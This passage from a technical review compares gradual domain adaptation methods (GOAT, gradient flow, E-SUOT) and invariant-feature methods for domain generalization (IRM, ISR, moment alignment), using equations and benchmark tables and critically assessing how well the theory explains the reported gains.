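| Rotated MNIST | 50.3 → 48.5 | 61.6 → 70.3 | 75.5 → 86.4 |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 40.5 → 79.1 | 67.6 → 90.3 | 77.4 → 91.8 |
| Portraits | 73.3 → 74.2 | 77.0 → 79.9 | 82.0 → 83.6 |
| CoverType | 63.0 → 66.5 | 66.9 → 69.8 | 67.7 → 69.7 |

On Color-Shift MNIST, GOAT helps most when no intermediate domains are given. The shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so the straight line from an image to its shifted copy passes through the true intermediate images. On Rotated MNIST, by contrast, all four versions of GOAT did worse than plain self-training when no intermediate domains were given, and the largest gain came with four given domains. He and colleagues suggest that a single geodesic across the full 45 degrees follows the rotation poorly. With four given domains, each gap is only 9 degrees, and a straight line approximates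 the rotation better.

The results on portraits are less clear. The intervals for self-training and GOAT do not overlap with two given domains (77.0 ± 1.3 and 79.9 ± 1.2), but they do with four (82.0 ± 1.4 and 83.6 ± 1.5). The gain also depends on choosing the right number of generated domains. If GOAT always generates four per gap, its accuracy on portraits stays within one point of self-training, however many domains are given. He and colleagues suggest choosing the number by checking accuracy on target examples with confident pseudo-labels, although they consider GOAT robust enough that this is generally unnecessary.

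They also report that GOAT, given two real intermediate domains, beats three one-step adaptation methods, given only source and target data, on all four datasets. Without intermediate data, GOAT still beats the best one-step method on Color-Shift MNIST (79.1% against 65.8%) and, by 0.4 points, on the portraits. It falls behind on Rotated MNIST (48.5% against 51.6%) and slightly on CoverType (66.5% against 67.0%).

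CoVi, which blends pairs of images and adds several other training techniques, is a closer comparison. It was designed for one-step adaptation, but He and colleagues applied it to each pair of neighbouring domains in turn, with the same network as GOAT. With four given domains, it reached 80.7% on Rotated MNIST, against GOAT's 86.4%. With none given, it reached 40.0% on Color-Shift MNIST, against 79.1%. On the portraits the two were nearly equal, for example 79.8% and 79.9% with two given domains. GOAT's figures for Rotated MNIST and the portraits are again its best in each case, while those for Color-Shift MNIST always use four generated domains per gap.

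### Later ways to generate the path

GOAT's plan does not use labels, so it can pair a source example of one class with a target example of another. The points between them then have no clear label. Zhuang and colleagues raised this objection and also argued that repeated pseudo-labelling can make training unstable. Their method moves each source example towards the target in small steps and lets it keep its original label. One step is

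$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta_1 s(x_t) + \sqrt{2\eta_1}\,\xi - \eta_2 \nabla L(x_t, h_t, y) + \eta_3 v(x_t)$$

The first term after $x_t$ moves the example towards regions where target data are dense, using a direction $s$ that a neural network estimates from target samples. The next term adds random noise $\xi$. The term with $L$ keeps the classifier's prediction $h_t(x_t)$ close to the original label $y$ and makes it more confident. The last term moves the example along a velocity $v$, which a second network learns from straight lines between source and target examples. This term also limits the effect of the noise. The classifier trains on the moved examples, with their original labels, as they approach the target.

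Keeping the labels helped most on digits rotated by 60 degrees, where self-training did badly when the path had many short steps. On the portraits, however, quadrupling $\eta_2$, the strength of the label term, lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 68.0%, because the examples moved away from the decision boundary instead of towards the target.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, identified a weakness in the first term. Estimating where target data are dense from samples alone is difficult, and a poor estimate can send examples to places where there are no target data. Their method, E-SUOT, chooses each new domain by solving

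$$p_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\rho}\ \frac{1}{2\eta} W_2^2(\rho, p_t) + D(\rho, p_{\text{target}})$$

The first term keeps the new domain $\rho$ near the current one, and the second, a measure of mismatch $D$, pulls it towards the target. Chen and colleagues rewrote the problem so that it needs only averages over samples. One network learns to score locations, and a second learns to move each example to a high-scoring location without moving it too far.

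Training the two networks against each other is unstable, partly because there may be more than one best way to move the source examples. A source cluster halfway between two target clusters, for example, could go to either. Chen and colleagues therefore added an entropy term, which lets them train the scoring network first and gives it a unique optimum. Without that term, accuracy on the portraits fell from 86.4% to 74.8%. E-SUOT still assumes that an example keeps its label as it moves, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a strong shift in labels could break this assumption.

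Both papers tested their methods on the portraits and on digits rotated by 45 and 60 degrees, after reducing the features to a few dimensions. The methods that generate intermediate domains used no real intermediate data. In each cell below, the first accuracy is from Zhuang and colleagues and the second is from Chen and colleagues.

| Method | Portraits | Digits, 45° | Digits, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
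| No adaptation | 76.5 / 71.2 | 57.1 / 58.4 | 37.5 / 36.8 |
| Self-training with four real intermediate domains | 81.5 / 76.1 | 66.5 / 59.2 | 56.9 / 39.9 |
| GOAT | 83.2 / 74.9 | 61.5 / 65.0 | 46.3 / 37.2 |
| Gradient flow | 86.2 / 83.4 | 67.7 / 57.7 | 54.2 / 40.8 |
| E-SUOT | – / 86.4 | – / 72.1 | – / 51.0 |

Gradient flow and E-SUOT each beat GOAT in the paper that introduced them, but results for the same method differ widely between the two papers, even though Chen and colleagues used the reduced features that Zhuang and colleagues had provided. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, gradient flow scores 6 points above GOAT in Zhuang and colleagues' paper and 7 points below it in Chen and colleagues' paper. At 60 degrees, gradient flow's original result of 54.2% is higher than E-SUOT's 51.0%, and real intermediate data gave 56.9% in Zhuang and colleagues' paper. The evidence that both methods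 improve on GOAT is therefore strongest on the portraits, and their ranking on the rotated digits is uncertain.

Gains are small when the starting features are already good. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, CoVi alone averages 73.1%. Adding gradient flow raises this to 73.6% in the first paper, and adding E-SUOT instead raises it to 73.5% in the second.

In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer method that learns continuous movement between real domains. They train one network to predict the direction from each domain to the next and another to carry labelled source features to the current domain. A fixed source classifier must still classify the carried features correctly, which discourages the encoder from mixing up the classes. They report 97.0% accuracy on Rotated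 MNIST and 87.6% on the portraits, against 86.4% and 83.6% for GOAT. The GOAT figures match the best ones He and colleagues had published, so Huang and colleagues probably did not run both methods in the same experiment. The method also depends on real intermediate data. When Huang and colleagues removed the only intermediate domain between upright digits and digits rotated by 60 degrees, accuracy was lower than with an intermediate domain at any angle they tested. Accuracy was highest when that domain was near 30 degrees.

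## Recovering features that hold across environments

In domain generalization, unlike gradual adaptation, a learner must identify reliable features from its training environments alone. The group developed Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery (ISR) to do this, in response to a negative result about an earlier method, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM).

### Why IRM needs many environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM in 2019. It trains a featurizer $\Phi$, which turns inputs into features, together with a classifier $\beta$ that uses them. IRM minimizes the average loss over $E$ environments, but it allows only features for which a single classifier is optimal in every environment:

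$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} \mathcal{R}^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \in \arg\min_{\beta'} \mathcal{R}^e(\Phi,\beta') \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $\mathcal{R}^e$ is the loss in environment $e$. The idea is that a spurious feature needs a different weight in each environment, so the constraint should exclude it. This problem is hard to solve, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty.

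Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a simple model. The label $y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. Two sets of hidden features depend on it, and in the linear case the learner observes only a fixed mixture $x$ of the two:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = Az_c + Bz_e$$

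The invariant features $z_c$ have the same Gaussian distribution for a given label in every environment. The mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the $d_s$ spurious features $z_e$ change with the environment. The goal is to find the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses only $z_c$.

Ignoring $z_e$ can reduce accuracy. Suppose there is one feature of each type, both with variance 1, the classes are equally common, and the means are $\mu_c = 1$ and $\mu_e = 2$. The best classifier for this environment uses both features and is 98.7% accurate, while the invariant predictor is 84.1% accurate. If $\mu_e$ is −2 in a new environment, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 9% and the invariant predictor's stays at 84.1%.

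Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, IRM finds the invariant predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, its optimum relies on spurious features. For example, two spurious features with variance 1 might have means $(2y, 0)$ in one environment and $(0, 2y)$ in another, where $y$ is the label (1 or −1). Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so the same weight on the sum is optimal in both and satisfies IRM's constraint. In a third environment with means $(-2y, 0)$, the sum points to the wrong class.

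In general, a combination $p$ of spurious features satisfies the constraint if $p \cdot \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$ has the same value in every environment. This gives $E$ equations in $d_s + 1$ unknowns (the entries of $p$ and the common value). A nonzero solution always exists if $E \le d_s$, and normally none exists if $E > d_s$.

If $x$ is a nonlinear function of the hidden features, IRM can fail even with many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all training data and incurs almost no IRMv1 penalty, but behaves like an ERM classifier in environments far enough from the training ones. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues also found that IRM's practical form can generalize worse than ERM on very simple problems.

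### ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov

In the first ISR paper, Wang and colleagues keep the linear model but replace IRM's optimization with a direct estimate of the spurious directions. The average input with label 1 in environment $e$ is $A\mu_c + B\mu_e$. Since $A\mu_c$ is the same everywhere, the averages of two environments can differ only because of spurious features. ISR-Mean uses this in three steps:

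1. It computes the average input with label 1 in each environment.
2. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, to these averages.
3. It keeps only the directions in which the averages do not vary, and trains an ordinary linear classifier on the data projected onto them.

ISR-Cov applies the same idea to covariances. For inputs with label 1, the covariance is $\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$, so subtracting one environment's covariance from another's leaves

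$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\, BB^\top$$

The algorithm keeps the directions in which this difference is zero.

Suppose $x = (1,0)\,z_c + (1,1)\,z_e$, where the invariant feature $z_c$ has mean 1 in both environments and the spurious feature $z_e$ has mean 2 in one and −1 in the other. The class averages are then (3, 2) and (0, −1), which differ by (3, 3). The perpendicular direction is (1, −1), and projecting onto it gives $x_1 - x_2 = (z_c + z_e) - z_e = z_c$. If the spurious variances are 1 and 4, the covariances differ by a matrix whose entries are all 3 (up to sign). That matrix maps (1, −1) to zero, so ISR-Cov finds the same direction.

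Wang and colleagues proved that ISR-Mean finds the optimal invariant predictor from $d_s + 1$ environments, provided that the differences between their spurious means span all $d_s$ dimensions. ISR-Cov needs only two environments if their spurious variances differ. Two is the fewest possible, because invariant and spurious features can't be told apart within a single environment. Both theorems assume unlimited data in each environment.

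ISR-Mean therefore needs as many environments as IRM, and it also fails in the example with means (2, 0) and (0, 2), where it keeps the sum. Its advantages are that it always reaches the global optimum and needs no condition on the variances.

ISR-Cov can work with only two environments because a single number, $\sigma_e^2$, sets the variance of every spurious feature, so these variances all change together. If two spurious features had variances (1, 1) in one environment and (4, 1) in the other, ISR-Cov would detect only the first feature. With finite data, sampling noise can also hide the difference between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ when they are close. The version used in the experiments therefore combines the results from several pairs of environments where it can.

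At about the same time, *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) described an algorithm that Wang and colleagues consider similar to ISR-Cov but based on stricter assumptions. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues called their algorithm "extremely brittle" and too dependent on the data model to extend to other settings. They preferred a method that discards spurious dimensions in rounds and, in each round, uses new environments to find features whose covariances match. The number of environments this method needs grows only with the logarithm of $d_s$.

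### Tests on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues used benchmarks from the developers of IRM. The data had five invariant and five spurious dimensions and came from 2 to 10 environments, with 10,000 examples per environment. They averaged the results over 50 random seeds. In the test data, they shuffled the spurious features among the examples so these no longer predicted the label.

One benchmark imitates the task of classifying cows, which usually appear on grass, and camels, which usually appear on sand. Both ISR algorithms matched the optimal invariant predictor on it with few environments and clearly beat IRMv1 and ERM. The benchmark is easier than its five spurious dimensions suggest, because only one combination of them is related to the label.

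In another benchmark, the spurious means vary freely but the variances do not. ISR matched the optimum once there were more than five environments, while the other methods needed more. ISR-Cov assumes that the variances vary, so Wang and colleagues made a version of the benchmark in which they do. There, ISR-Cov matched the optimum with two or more environments. These results agree with the theorems, but the data largely follow the model that the theorems assume.

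### Tests on images and text

For real data, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained network with ISR and tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are spuriously associated with contradiction.

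They trained the networks with ERM, reweighting (which gives rare groups more weight), or GroupDRO. GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the highest loss among the groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, for the original last layer, then ISR-Mean, then ISR-Cov.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9 / 76.1 / 82.5 | 87.7 / 88.0 / 88.7 | 90.8 / 90.4 / 91.0 |
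| CelebA | 46.4 / 55.4 / 79.7 | 84.4 / 90.1 / 88.8 | 88.2 / 91.0 / 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 / 72.6 / 74.2 | 64.7 / 67.9 / 66.3 | 78.4 / 79.0 / 78.9 |

ISR greatly improves the accuracy of networks trained by ERM, but none of them matches GroupDRO alone, even with ISR. Adding ISR to GroupDRO raises accuracy by 2 to 3 points on CelebA and about half a point on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, ISR-Cov raises it by 0.2 points and ISR-Mean lowers it by 0.4. The changes on Waterbirds and MultiNLI are smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

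Wang and colleagues write that average accuracy stays about the same. That is true in most cases, but ISR-Cov lowered the ERM network's average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 90.1%.

ISR needs environment labels for only some of the training examples. With labels for a random 10% of the Waterbirds training data, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy on ERM networks. With labels for half of the data, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%. Both tests reused settings chosen for the experiment with all the labels.

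Wang and colleagues also tried features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. An ordinary linear classifier on these features had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0% on Waterbirds. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8% and ISR-Cov to 55.8%. ISR-Mean did better here, although ISR-Cov has the stronger theorem and did better with the ERM networks.

### How far the theorems explain these gains

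Each of the three real datasets has only two environments. ISR-Mean can find at most one spurious direction from two averages, so its theorem covers these datasets only if each has exactly one spurious direction. Wang and colleagues assumed one direction for ISR-Mean and tuned the number for ISR-Cov. The image features have 2,048 dimensions and are not guaranteed to be Gaussian, nor are all spurious variances guaranteed to change together.

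The environments in Waterbirds also differ from those in the model, where each label has the same probability in every environment. Waterbirds uses two backgrounds as environments, and about 85% of the training images with water show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those with land. ISR-Mean is still sensible here because it looks for the direction in which the average picture of a bird changes with the background. That is a plausible reason for the gains, but it is not the one in the theorem.

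The algorithms in the experiments also differ slightly from those in the proofs. They first reduce the number of feature dimensions, then shrink the spurious directions instead of removing them, and sometimes keep the original classifier.

Part of the gain might come simply from replacing the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) argues for this simpler remedy. According to the 2023 ISR paper by Wang and colleagues, retraining only the last layer on group-balanced data matches or beats GroupDRO. ERM networks therefore seem to learn useful invariant features but weight them badly. ISR does not need balanced data for its final step, but the main experiments do not compare it with a last layer retrained this way. The CLIP test comes closer to that comparison because both of its classifiers are new, and it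 suggests that removing the spurious direction itself helps.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### More classes and continuous targets

The 2023 paper extends ISR-Mean to $k$ classes. In the two-class model, the spurious means of the classes are opposites, so the second class adds no information. If each class has its own spurious means, ISR-Multiclass can find up to $E - 1$ spurious directions from each class and combine them. The theorem requires $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ environments. With five spurious dimensions, that is four environments for two classes and two for five classes.

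The stated assumption is too weak for this theorem. It requires the spurious means to span all $d_s$ dimensions, but the algorithm uses only their differences between environments. In the example above, the means are (2, 0) and (0, 2) for one class and their opposites for the other. These means span both dimensions, so the algorithm should succeed with two environments according to the theorem. But the differences for both classes lie along (1, −1), so the algorithm again keeps the sum. The result holds if the differences span all $d_s$ dimensions, as they normally do when the means are drawn independently at random. The synthetic tests used random means, and their results roughly matched the formula.

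Wang and colleagues also tested ISR-Multiclass on handwritten digits, where each digit usually has its own colour in training but a random colour in testing. It raised the average accuracy of an ERM network from 58.2% to 78.5%. Accuracy on the worst of the 100 combinations of digit and colour rose from 0% to 21.9%, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points. The average accuracy of a network trained by IRM rose from 73.9% to 82.0%. All these figures are far below the 99.0% of a reference model unaffected by the spurious correlation.

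Continuous targets have no classes, so ISR-Regression uses the average of all inputs in each environment. Unlike in the classification model, the invariant features determine the target, $y = w \cdot z_c + b$. They also influence the spurious features, in a way that differs between environments. The theorem again requires $d_s + 1$ environments.

With unlimited data, ordinary least squares (ERM) would find the same predictor as ISR-Regression in this model. The invariant features predict the target exactly, so the lowest possible error is zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, a linear predictor with zero error in every environment must give the spurious features no weight. ERM did worse in the synthetic test, but there the spurious features were 50 times as large as the invariant ones, which makes the right predictor harder to learn in practice.

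The gains on more realistic data were modest. One task was to predict the rotation of a clothing image whose colour was correlated with its angle in training. ISR-Regression reduced the error of an ERM network from 0.262 to 0.247, while a reference model reached 0.112. Because Wang and colleagues grouped the images into environments by redness, the average angle also differed between environments. This violates the assumption that invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, so the algorithm could remove useful information along with the colour.

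One experiment used law school data to predict students' undergraduate grades. For an ERM network, ISR-Regression raised the share of variance explained in the worse-predicted gender group from 16.3% to 19.3%. The reference model explained 29.9%.

### Moment alignment and the comparison with ERM

Zhao's group later looked for a theory that would cover several methods at once. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, study how the loss in each environment changes as the classifier's weights $\theta$ change. The gradient $\nabla L_i$ is the slope of the loss in environment $i$, and the Hessian $H_i$ is its curvature. Their algorithm, Closed-Form Moment Alignment (CMA), minimizes

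$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big( L_i + \alpha\,\|\nabla L_i - \overline{\nabla L}\|^2 + \beta\,\|H_i - \overline{H}\|^2 \Big)$$

where $K$ is the number of environments and the bars denote averages over them. If one classifier is optimal everywhere, all the slopes are zero at that point, and the curvatures determine how fast each loss rises nearby. When the curvatures match, a nearly optimal classifier for one environment is nearly optimal for the others. IRMv1 and earlier methods that match only gradients or only Hessians reduce parts of the same bound. CMA computes both from formulas, which makes a training step on one image benchmark take about twice as long as with ERM, compared with 20 times for an earlier method based on sampling.

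The theory assumes that the target is a mixture of the training environments. This is a strong assumption because the loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the losses on its parts, so any classifier that does well in every training environment also does well on the target, whatever its gradients and Hessians. The difficult case for domain generalization is a target that is not such a mixture, such as one where a spurious correlation reverses. Chen, Si and colleagues write that the assumption generally holds, but also list it as a limitation that may be impossible to check in practice.

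In one set of experiments, Zhao's group used ISR-Mean to prepare the features before training linear classifiers on them. Compared with ERM, CMA raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 86.2% on Waterbirds, from 72.2% to 74.2% on CelebA and from 68.8% to 69.7% on MultiNLI. The group used ISR so that one classifier would be optimal in all environments, but the ISR theorem does not guarantee this for features like these.

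Researchers have doubted for years whether such methods beat ERM on unfamiliar environments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues cited experiments in which IRM and its variants did not consistently beat ERM under fair comparison. The 2025 paper reports similar results on five datasets from DomainBed, a standard benchmark collection. The table shows average accuracy in percent for two ways of choosing each method's settings. CORAL matches feature covariances across environments, and Fishr matches the variances of gradients.

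| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.0 | 68.7 |
| Fishr | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| CMA | 68.3 | 71.5 |

CMA outperforms ERM by 0.2 points without target data and by 2.3 points with labelled target data, which domain generalization does not allow. Chen, Si and colleagues argue that few people would deploy a model without checking it on some target examples, and they do not claim to surpass existing methods. They tried only five settings per method instead of the recommended 20.

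About two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single dataset of coloured digits. In its hardest test, the colour that predicts one label in the training environments predicts the opposite label in the target. With settings chosen on the training environments, ERM scored 10.1% and CMA 10.0%. Choosing the settings on target data raised ERM to 25.0% and CMA to 44.3%, both below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.
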